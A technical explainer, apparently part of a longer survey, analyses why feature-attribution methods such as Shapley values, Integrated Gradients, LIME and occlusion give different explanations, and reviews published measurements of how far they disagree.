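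Under the new baseline, *x*₁ scores 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. *x*₂ scores 0 because *x*₁ keeps the ReLU off throughout, so turning *x*₂ on changes nothing. Completeness holds in both rows because the totals, 1.4 − 0 and 1.4 − 1, equal the output score minus the baseline score.

Neither baseline is wrong. If *x*₁ is on in nearly every example, then (1, 0, 0) describes a typical case, and the scores show what sets this input apart from it. Someone who wants to know whether *x*₁ matters at all would need a baseline in which *x*₁ is off.

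Averaging over many baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version of the Shapley value that draws the baseline at random from a distribution and takes the expected score. Suppose a fraction *p* of the draws are (0, 0, 0) and the rest are (1, 0, 0). The scores are then (0.5*p*, 0.5*p*, 0.4), and *x*₃ ranks first unless *p* is at least 0.8. Two analysts who draw baselines from different sets of examples could therefore rank the features differently for the same network and input.

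On real images, whatever replaces the hidden pixels can itself be evidence. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water looks dark. A common way to hide part of an image is to fill it with the darkest value in the data, but in a radar image this adds what looks like water more than it removes information. The paper compared five fillings, including the average of the dry pixels, a patch from another image and the region's own pixels in random order. With the network and basic method held fixed, the choice of filling and patch could give ambiguous and even contradictory maps.

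Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, sort the options into three. Let *S* be the set of features that keep their actual values *x*_S, and let −*S* be the others. The value *v*(*S*), the output score with only the features in *S* on, can then be

- baseline masking: *f*(*x*_S, *b*_−S), with fixed values *b* for the missing features;
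- marginal masking: E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_−S)], the average output when the missing features take values from the data, regardless of what *x*_S is;
- conditional masking: E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S], the average output over cases that share the values *x*_S.

Marginal masking can give the model impossible inputs. Filling in a random weight for a person two metres tall will sometimes produce 40 kilograms, and the model's output for that input may be close to arbitrary. Conditional masking keeps to realistic cases, but it gives a feature credit for the information it carries about other features. Fumagalli and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated model that used only three of its four features. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, knowing any single feature shifted the expected output by about the same amount, so conditional masking gave the unused feature as high a score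 as the rest.

That result is a mistake if we want to know which columns the model uses, but correct if we want to know how much we can learn about the model's output from a column.

### Dividing a joint effect

When two features act together, no measurement can establish how much of the result belongs to each. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a model that recognises a study room:

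*f* = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. The book adds 3 by itself, and the remaining 2 appear only when all three objects are there. The Shapley value gives the book a third of that joint effect, for a score of 3.67. Occlusion gives it all of the joint effect, for a score of 5, because removing the book destroys both terms. But removing the desk or the lamp also destroys the joint effect, so occlusion gives each of them 2, and the three scores add up to 9.

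Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen methods amount to weighted sums of separate effects and joint effects, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights. They propose that a faithful method should assign each feature all of its separate effect and divide joint effects only among the features involved, and that the shares of each joint effect should add up to the whole effect. Occlusion fails the last condition. By their analysis, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meet all three. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still disagree on the small network, as we saw, because the conditions don't fix the proportions in which a joint effect is divided.

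Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide credit for the same product differently. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model containing *x*₁*x*₂². Consider that term alone, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). It stays at 0 if only one feature changes from its baseline value, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. At the point (α, α), the slope is α² for *x*₁ and 2α² for *x*₂, so the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. *x*₂ gets more because the output is more sensitive to it along that line.

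Fumagalli and colleagues order three measures of a feature's effect by how much they count its interactions with other features. The pure effect is measured with all other features off, so it ignores interactions. The partial effect, which is the Shapley value, averages over everything from all other features off to all of them on, and shares interactions equally. The full effect is measured with all other features on, so it counts interactions completely. Occlusion computes a full effect.

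These measures can have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a rating of about 0.81. The word "but" has a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. By itself, it slightly lowers the model's rating, but next to "bad" it signals that the criticism is about to be reversed. "But" would therefore appear as criticism on a map of pure effects and as praise on a map of Shapley values.

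### Separating the effects of masking and interactions

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build on this work and define disagreement as a difference that comes from either the masking or the treatment of interactions. Their example is

*f* = 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄.

*X*₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0, while *X*₂ and *X*₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. *X*₄ depends on *X*₃: it is normally distributed around whatever value *X*₃ has. The average output is 0. At the point where all four features equal 1, the output is 6, and the definitions give six different explanations:

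| Masking | Interactions | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ | *X*₄ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *X*₄ |
| Marginal | Shared | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | *X*₄ |
| Marginal | Counted in full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | *X*₁ and *X*₂ |
| Conditional | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 | *X*₃ |
| Conditional | Shared | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 | *X*₃ |
| Conditional | Counted in full | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0 | *X*₁ and *X*₂ |

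*X*₁ has no separate effect because its term, 3*X*₁*X*₂, is equally likely to be positive or negative when *X*₂ is unknown. When *X*₂ is known to be 1, the term equals 3, and equal sharing gives *X*₁ half of that.

The separate effect of *X*₃ is 1 under marginal masking, which is its coefficient in the formula. Under conditional masking, learning that *X*₃ = 1 also raises the expected value of *X*₄ from 0 to 1, which adds 2, so the score is 3. The score for *X*₄ drops to 0 in the last row because, once *X*₃ is known to be 1, *X*₄ is already expected to be 1. Conditional masking has in effect created an interaction between *X*₃ and *X*₄ that the formula doesn't contain.

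Herbinger and colleagues describe the two sources of disagreement in two theorems. Theorem 1 covers explanations with the same masking. It says that any difference between their scores for feature *i* is a weighted sum of interactions that involve *i*:

φ₁(*i*) − φ₂(*i*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × Δ(*S*),

where the sum runs over every set *S* that contains *i* and at least one other feature. The interaction of the set is

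Δ(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*L*), summed over all subsets *L* of *S*.

For a pair of features, Δ(*S*) is *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither). An explanation that leaves out interactions gives each Δ(*S*) a weight of 0, one that splits them equally among the features involved gives it 1/|*S*|, and one that counts them in full gives it 1. *w*(*S*) is the difference between the two explanations' weights.

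The theorem explains part of the disagreement over the small network. There, the interaction between *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is negative because either feature alone has the same effect as both together. Alone, *x*₁ has an effect of 1. Adding half of the interaction gives the Shapley value, 0.5, and adding all of it gives the occlusion score, 0. *x*₃ has no interactions, so it gets 0.4 from both methods.

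Theorem 3 covers the other case, where two explanations treat interactions in the same way but one uses conditional masking and the other marginal masking. For a single prediction, the difference between them is what we get by applying that same treatment of interactions to

δ(*x*, *S*) = E[(*r*(*X*_−S) − 1) × *f*(*x*_S, *X*_−S)].

Here *r* is the probability density of the missing features' values given *x*_S, divided by their overall density. E is the average over the marginal distribution. If the features are independent, *r* is 1 everywhere and the difference is zero. For *X*₃ in the example, δ is 3 − 1 = 2, the gap between its separate effects in the table. The theorem requires *r* to be well defined, so the conditional distribution can't give weight to values that the marginal distribution rules out.

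Herbinger and colleagues write that disagreement arises solely from these two sources, but that is partly true by definition, because they compare only explanations that fit their scheme and have the same kind of target and the same units. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying framework doesn't fully cover LIME, which weights samples by distance, and that some gradient methods combine derivatives at a finer level than the framework's effects. In the investment formula, slopes and contributions rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the formula has no interactions and its two features could be independent.

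### The size of the neighbourhood

LIME's scores for the small network changed with its width setting, and SmoothGrad's with the amount of noise. Han and colleagues treat this as the general case. In their account, an explanation is a simple model *g*, usually linear, that imitates the network *f* around the input *x*₀. A method chooses

*g** = the *g* that minimises E[ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random disturbance that defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the disturbed input. Eight methods differ only in these two ingredients:

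| Method | Neighbourhood | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added normal noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Added normal noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous features) | Added normal noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input multiplied by a random number close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
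| LIME | Random features switched off, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Drops in output |

The table assumes a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the linear model whose slopes best match the network's along the line from the baseline to the input. A linear model has one fixed slope per feature, while the network's slopes vary along that line. The fixed slope with the smallest average squared distance from the network's slopes is their average. Multiplying each feature's average slope by the feature's value gives the formula for Integrated Gradients.

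The choice of neighbourhood can matter more than the choice of loss. SmoothGrad matches the model's slopes and C-LIME matches its outputs, but with enough samples of the same Gaussian noise they converge on the same scores. Han and colleagues also computed explanations for a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group with similar scores.

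Their "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation can imitate the network well in every neighbourhood. Let *d* be the worst error of the best simple model over the whole range of possible inputs:

*d* = min over *g* of the max over *x* of ℓ(*f*, *g*, 0, *x*).

Suppose every simple model that could serve as an explanation has a worst error of at least *d* across all inputs. Then even if an explanation's error never exceeds some small ε in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least *d*. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from *x*₀, the input being explained, to the input where the explanation fits worst, because its error at that second input is at least *d*.

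In the small network, *d* is 1/3 when every feature is between 0 and 1 and the error is the absolute difference. The best linear formula is 1/3 + (2/3)*x*₁ + (1/3)*x*₂ + 0.4*x*₃. The gradient corresponds to the formula 1 + 0.4*x*₃, which is exact wherever the ReLU is off but has an error of 1 at the baseline.

The theorem holds for any type of network or data, provided that the loss is zero only when *g* and *f* match throughout the neighbourhood. But it doesn't show that two sensible neighbourhoods must lead to conflicting explanations. If the network itself belongs to the class of simple models, *d* is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even when *d* is above 0, the new neighbourhood may extend to inputs far from *x*₀ that nobody cares about. Stronger evidence that sensible neighbourhoods can lead to conflicting explanations comes from particular cases, such as LIME's change of ranking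 at a moderate width.

The account also leaves out methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so neither method can be an approximation of that function.

### Pixels, patches and regions

A region's score is generally not the sum of its pixels' scores, as occluding *x*₁ and *x*₂ together showed. Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a network that classifies handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle, but occluding single pixels did not. When they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, the occlusion ranking changed the network's score faster for the first 20 or so pixels, and the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it faster after that. They suggest that deleting any one pixel in the middle hardly affects the score,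 but deleting several together does.

On photographs, Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion focused on the main subject only when the grey squares were large. Schlegel and Hänsch tested squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide on images 512 pixels wide, as well as superpixels of matching size. Larger patches got larger scores because they changed more of the image, but they also mixed kinds of terrain. A large square over a narrow river covers mostly dry land, so its score can differ from that of a superpixel that follows the riverbanks, and you can't tell from the score which part of the square was responsible.

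Grouping some features can also change the scores of features outside the group. If we treat the desk and lamp in the study room as a single item, "furniture", the joint effect of 2 is split between two items instead of three. The book's Shapley value rises from 3.67 to 4, although neither the room nor the model has changed. Splitting a word into several pieces, as language models often do, can similarly change the scores of the other words in a sentence.

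### Signs, scaling and smoothing

Identical scores can look different when they are drawn as maps. In the small network, the gradient and the Shapley value for *x*₃ are both 0.4. Programs often divide a map's scores by the highest one before colouring it, which turns the gradient scores (0, 0, 0.4) into (0, 0, 1) and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) into (1, 1, 0.8). *x*₃ is then the brightest feature on the gradient map and the dimmest on the Shapley map, so a viewer would conclude that the methods disagree about *x*₃, even though it is the only feature to which they give the same score.

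Ancona and colleagues left the original saliency map out of their comparison because its absolute values hide negative evidence. Some methods discard negative signals earlier, during the backward pass. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, notes that this may reduce noise and make the map easier to look at. Discarding these signals also removes information about what counted against the prediction.

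The meaning of colours also varies between papers. Ancona and colleagues use red for features that support the output and blue for those that suppress it, while Schlegel and Hänsch use blue for regions that support the prediction and red for those that interfere with it.

Blurring a finished map averages neighbouring scores. If two adjacent pixels have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, blurring can bring both to 0, making the area look irrelevant. Blurring the absolute values would leave both at 0.5. Maps built from patches need interpolation to fill the gaps between patch centres, so a smooth transition between two patches comes from the interpolation, not from measurements of the pixels in between.

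### When the methods must agree

In some models these choices make no difference. Each guarantee of agreement covers particular methods and depends on particular assumptions:

| Explanations | Must agree if |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion | The model is linear and the baseline is zero |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | The model is a sum of smooth functions of single features, or a sum of products of different features, and both use the same baseline |
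| Pure, partial and full effects | The feature has no interactions, and the masking is the same |
| Marginal and conditional masking | The features are independent |
| Marginal and baseline masking | The model is linear and the baseline is the average input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input | Every nonlinear step is a ReLU |

The first and last rows come from Ancona and colleagues and refer to the standard version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The second row comes from Feng and colleagues, and the rest follow from the results of Fumagalli, Herbinger and their colleagues. Marginal masking can also match baseline masking in some nonlinear models, such as *x*₁*x*₂, if the features are independent as well.

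Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion agree when a model is additive, meaning that its features don't interact, but gradient times input can still differ. For *f* = *x*² with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the first three give 9, the actual change in the output. Gradient times input gives 18, because it applies the slope at the input all the way back to zero. The plain gradient needs even stricter conditions to match the others, as the investments showed. It is certain to match them only if the model is linear and every feature is exactly one unit above its baseline, as when all features are on/off switches that are on.

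Ancona and colleagues also prove a converse. For the five methods in the first row, the model must be linear, or behave that way on the task, for the scores of every group of features to add up to the change in output from removing that group. In the small network, no scores can meet this requirement. Removing *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone changes nothing, so both scores would have to be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1.0, so the scores would also have to add up to 1.0.

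Real networks are sometimes nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues found that the five methods were equivalent on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context. In their tests, DeepLIFT also usually approximated Integrated Gradients well, but it failed on a network that multiplies internal signals together, where it loses completeness.

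The conditions apply to the trained network, not to the process that produced the data. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated examples from an additive formula, for which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values should be identical. The trained networks were only approximately additive, so the two methods gave slightly different scores. If the data come from an additive process, the explanations will therefore probably be similar, but they may not match exactly.

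## How much do attribution methods disagree on the same model?

The best-known measurements come from Krishna, Han and colleagues in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024). They interviewed people who use explanations at work, turned the answers into six measures of agreement, and used these to compare six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. Agreement between two methods ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending on the data and the measure.

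### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies in the American technology and financial sectors. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree in some way. The interviewees were recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so both proportions are probably higher than among data scientists in general.

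When asked what they would call a disagreement between explanations, 21 interviewees mentioned different sets of top features, which for most of them meant the top 5 to 10. Nineteen mentioned different signs, and 18 mentioned a different order among the top features. Sixteen also counted it as a disagreement when two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision, swapped places. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the model only if the first explanation was right.

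Of the 25 people, 24 thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a probability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which applies both methods to tables, therefore divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores before comparing sizes, a step that isn't needed for comparing rankings.

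### Six measures and their chance levels

For two explanations of the same prediction, each one's top list is the *k* features with the largest absolute scores, out of *d* features. Krishna and colleagues define the six measures as follows. The last column, derived from these definitions, gives the average for two unrelated explanations, assuming every order is equally likely and each sign is a coin toss.

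| Measure | Formula | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top lists / *k* | *k*/*d* |
| Rank agreement | features in both top lists with the same rank / *k* | 1/*d* |
| Sign agreement | features in both top lists with the same sign / *k* | *k*/(2*d*) |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both top lists with the same rank and sign / *k* | 1/(2*d*) |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over a chosen set of features | 0 |
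| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs in the same order / all pairs in the chosen set | 1/2 |

The chance level for feature agreement is *k*/*d* because each feature on one list has a *k*/*d* chance of being on the other. For rank agreement it is 1/*d* because the feature ranked third on one list, for example, has a 1/*d* chance of being third on the other.

These levels vary so much that a score like 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing *k* and *d*. For one dataset with seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two lists of five out of seven always share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. For the news texts, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, so random lists average about 0.25. Rank agreement by chance is 0.14 for the seven-feature dataset and about 0.02 for the news texts.

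Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. On the seven-feature dataset, a pair of methods could therefore pass on feature agreement while barely beating random lists. Rank agreement has the opposite problem, because it gives no credit for a near miss. Here are two small changes to a ranking of seven features, with *k* = 5:

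| Change | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Pairwise rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth and fifth features swap places | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| The first feature drops to fifth, and the next four move up | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Both changes count as non-trivial disagreement under rank agreement, though neither would alarm most readers. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that subtracts 1/*k* for each place by which a feature's two ranks differ. It gives 0.92 and 0.68 for these two changes, and it showed somewhat more agreement than the strict version on the real data.

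Some of the difference between two explanations can also be random noise. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random sampling, so their explanations vary between runs. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and used 2,000 for the tables. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* instead measures the noise by explaining the same predictions repeatedly with different random seeds. It calls a change in a score large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that repetition alone produces. A gap between two methods that falls below this threshold is not evidence that they disagree.

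### Tables

COMPAS is a commercial program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset has seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, including age, number of prior crimes, sex and race. Krishna and colleagues trained four models to predict whether the program had rated a defendant as high or low risk. They used six explanation methods, which make 15 pairs: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. All six could run only on the logistic regression and the neural network, because the other two models were based on decision trees and have no gradients.

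For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. This count reflects the worst cases, not the typical one. With only seven features, the rank correlation of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so even two moderately similar methods will correlate negatively on some of the 1,198 defendants in the test set.

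Average scores were somewhat higher for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, partly because these two have the highest chance levels. Rank agreement fell as the top list got longer, which is more informative because its chance level is 1/*d* at any list length. The methods therefore agreed more often about which feature came first than about the order further down.

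The methods sometimes disagreed more on a second table, German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, which makes a match less likely. For rank agreement, this must be at least part of the reason, since chance agreement falls from 0.14 to 0.05. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't have this problem. Krishna and colleagues saw no drastic change in either measure across four tables with 7 to 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest table.

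The methods also disagreed about as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression, or more. The neural network's nonlinearity and feature interactions are enough to make even exact methods diverge, whether or not there is a single true explanation. Krishna and colleagues instead think that a more complex model makes it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so the methods produce different false ones.

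### News texts

The text dataset, AG News, consists of sentences from news articles on four topics. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, identified the topic correctly 91% of the time. Krishna and colleagues explained its predictions for 7,600 texts.

Rank agreement and signed rank agreement, which count a word only if it has the same position on both lists, were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That is correct for exact positions, but two methods can choose the same words and order them differently. Chance would give a rank agreement of about 0.02, so a value of 0.08 would be four times the chance level. Feature agreement, which counts shared words regardless of position, was 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input, or almost seven of their top 11 words. Random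 lists would be expected to give 0.25.

The perturbation methods agreed less with other methods. LIME's rank correlation with the others averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged only 0.113. KernelSHAP's ranking of the words in a text is therefore a very weak predictor of another method's ranking.

### Photographs

On photographs, the results depended heavily on what counted as a feature. The model was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the photographs were 1,449 images from a collection called PASCAL VOC, in which people have outlined the objects. Krishna and colleagues used these outlines as the regions for LIME and KernelSHAP, and found high agreement on every measure:

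| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP, over regions |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The four gradient methods, which score individual pixels, barely agreed with each other. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs also disagreed strongly.

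The agreement about regions and disagreement about pixels may partly reflect granularity, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, but the two results also come from different methods. KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME, and four regions have only 16 on/off combinations, so the 100 samples that Krishna and colleagues used could cover all of them. The two methods would then differ mainly in how they weight those combinations. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different kinds of quantities.

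Rank correlation over pixels is also a harsh test. Suppose an object covers a fraction *p* of a photograph, and two maps both rank every pixel of the object above every pixel of the background. If their orders within the object and within the background are unrelated, their rank correlation is about

ρ = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

For an object that covers 5% of the photograph, this is 0.14. The two maps agree completely about where the object is, and a viewer would probably call them similar, but the value is low because the background makes up 95% of the pixels and the order of those pixels is mostly noise.

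A correlation of 0.001 is even lower, and would be hard to explain this way unless the objects were tiny. It is easy to explain if pixels are ranked by signed scores. Both maps could then have all their large scores on the object but disagree about which of its pixels count for the class and which count against it, and the correlation would be about 0. The formula that Krishna and colleagues give doesn't specify whether pixels are ranked by signed or absolute scores. The correlation therefore shows that the two methods order the pixels differently, but not whether they mark the same objects. Averaging each gradient map over the outlined regions before comparing the maps would have shown whether they do.

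*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) comes closer to isolating granularity, because it compares the same two methods at two levels of detail. Its model detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings with several channels, one per sensor. The methods are DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines. They agreed very strongly on which channels mattered most overall, but within most single channels their scores correlated only weakly. The highest correlation within a channel was moderate, for a belt that tracks breathing at the abdomen. A doctor would therefore get nearly the same answer from both methods about which sensor the model relies on, but might get different answers about which moment in the signal mattered.

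### Which methods agree with each other

For every model, measure and list length on COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Any two methods from different pairs disagreed more.

This split follows from the methods' formulas. The gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes at or around the input, while the other two multiply slopes by the features' values. If one defendant has 12 prior crimes and another has none, the slope for prior crimes may be about the same for both, but multiplying by the value moves that feature up the first defendant's ranking and to the bottom of the second's. The same split appeared in Han and colleagues' life-expectancy network.

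*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compared attribution methods on models that relate brain scans to behaviour. In all of the best configurations, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input was at least 0.96. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient was negligible or slightly negative, and in one configuration it was −0.35.

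For a linear model with a baseline of zero, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input should agree exactly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this to check its own calculations. It trains a linear classifier on internal features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and confirms that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation rank those features identically, with a correlation of 1. It excludes features with a score of zero, because thousands of features that are irrelevant under every method would raise the correlation even if the methods disagreed about the rest.

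The news texts are a partial exception. The gradient and gradient times input belong to different groups, but their feature agreement on these texts was one of the better results. This may be because the LSTM represents each word by 300 numbers, while a table column is a single number, so a method has to combine 300 scores into one for each word. If the lists have similar overall sizes for most words, multiplying by the input changes the order of the words less than it changes the order of columns. Krishna and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

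### Correlation across predictions

Koenen and Wright (2024) question whether low agreement on feature rankings reflects a real difference between methods. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, they trained their own network on COMPAS to predict whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Like Krishna and colleagues, they found low agreement on rankings. They then correlated the scores that two methods gave the same feature across all defendants. Apart from the plain gradient methods, most methods correlated highly.

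Both results can be true at once, as one of their examples helps to show. Suppose a model has learned exactly the formula

*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃² + *X*₄,

where the features have averages of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. We can explain the output for the input (1.5, 2.1, 1.2, 1) using Integrated Gradients with two different baselines:

| Baseline | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ | *X*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.44 | 1 |
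| The averages | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.6 |

*X*₂ falls from first place to last because its value is large compared with zero but close to its average. No feature keeps its rank, so rank agreement is 0, and the rank correlation is −0.2. Over many inputs, however, the two sets of scores for *X*₂ have a correlation of exactly 1, because its score is *X*₂ with the zero baseline and *X*₂ − 2 with the average baseline. The same is true of every other feature, since changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by a constant.

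Koenen and Wright then ran simulations in which they knew each feature's true effect on the outcome. They generated data from additive formulas with 12 features, trained 200 networks for each setting, and correlated each method's scores with the true effects over 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with average baselines did well, and so did methods that approximate Shapley values. Gradient times input was nearly as good for linear effects, but much worse and less stable for curved ones. The gradient and SmoothGrad failed. Their correlations varied widely around zero for continuous features and were strongly negative for binary features.

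In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features had any effect, and the test was whether each method ranked those 10 highest. The gradient and SmoothGrad were among the best methods. For linear effects, they separated the 10 relevant features from the rest almost perfectly, while Integrated Gradients with an average baseline had clear weaknesses. It gives a feature that matters a lot overall a score near zero when the feature's value is near the baseline, whereas the gradient stays large. So a method can be poor at measuring a feature's contribution to one prediction but very good at detecting whether the model uses that feature.

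Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, and that their results contradict the disagreement problem. The first claim is convincing for the models they simulated, but they acknowledge that those models had no interactions or correlated features. Interactions can make two methods disagree even when they use the same baseline. The second claim goes too far, because the people in the interviews were comparing features within one prediction, where a shift in the baseline can change which feature ranks highest. A loan applicant wants to know what mattered most in their own case, and two methods can give conflicting answers to that even if their attributions correlate perfectly across all applicants.

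### Maps of disagreement

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) mapped where in an image two methods differ, which a single correlation can't show. They trained networks to recognise malaria parasites in images of blood cells, then compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP, and Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both build coarse heat maps from a layer's activations. For each pair, they rescaled both methods' maps to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and marked the pixels where the absolute difference was more than one standard deviation above its average. They made another map of the pixels that both methods scored unusually high.

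Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed over large, connected areas. In the EfficientNet-B0 network, they agreed on the centre of the parasite and differed near its edge, while in ResNet-18 they differed mainly inside the parasite. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both agreed and differed at isolated points scattered across the image.

That result seems odd at first because the two methods are closely related. The version of SHAP that Kanamugire and Djoumessi used averages the formula for Integrated Gradients over a set of background images, so in principle the methods differ only in whether they use one baseline or many. But the disagreement maps show only where the methods differ, not by how much. The threshold adapts to each pair of attribution maps, so it marks some pixels even if the two are nearly identical. Tiny, random differences across the whole image would also produce a salt-and-pepper pattern.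 Measuring the size of the disagreement would require a rank correlation or an average difference.

### Should methods that measure different things agree?

One objection to all these measurements is that there is no reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes little sense, because it amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers. For example, ranking the two investments by slope and by contribution gives opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1, yet both rankings are correct.

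The objection is right that none of these numbers is an error rate. A rank agreement of 0.1 doesn't mean that 90% of explanations are wrong, and we can't use it to choose between the two methods.

The numbers measure how much an explanation depends on the choice of method. Nearly all the interviewees said that the scores weren't comparable, so they had already accepted most of the objection. But they still expected the methods to agree on the most important features, and many people use whichever method is available to find out which features mattered most. That is harmless if the methods nearly always give the same top features on that kind of model. It isn't harmless on the COMPAS network, where switching from the gradient to Integrated Gradients often changes the order of the features for the same defendant.

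The choice of attribution method can also change what a study concludes. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) uses saliency maps to score the quality of image generators and compares the scores with human judgments. The scores correlated strongly with human judgments when the maps came from GradientSHAP or SmoothGrad, but not when they were coarse heat maps of the Grad-CAM type, although those appeared to work on images only 32 pixels wide.

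The objection also doesn't apply to methods meant to estimate the same quantity. Two programs that estimate Shapley values with the same masking should agree up to sampling error. If they don't, at least one has a bug or too few samples, and correlating their outputs is an easy way to detect such problems.

High agreement needs the same caution. According to the MRI study, its correlation of 0.96 reflects the consistency of two related methods and doesn't establish that either is faithful to the model. For example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give a black ball on a white background a score of 0, even if the classifier relied on the ball.

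## Do attention maps agree with attribution scores?

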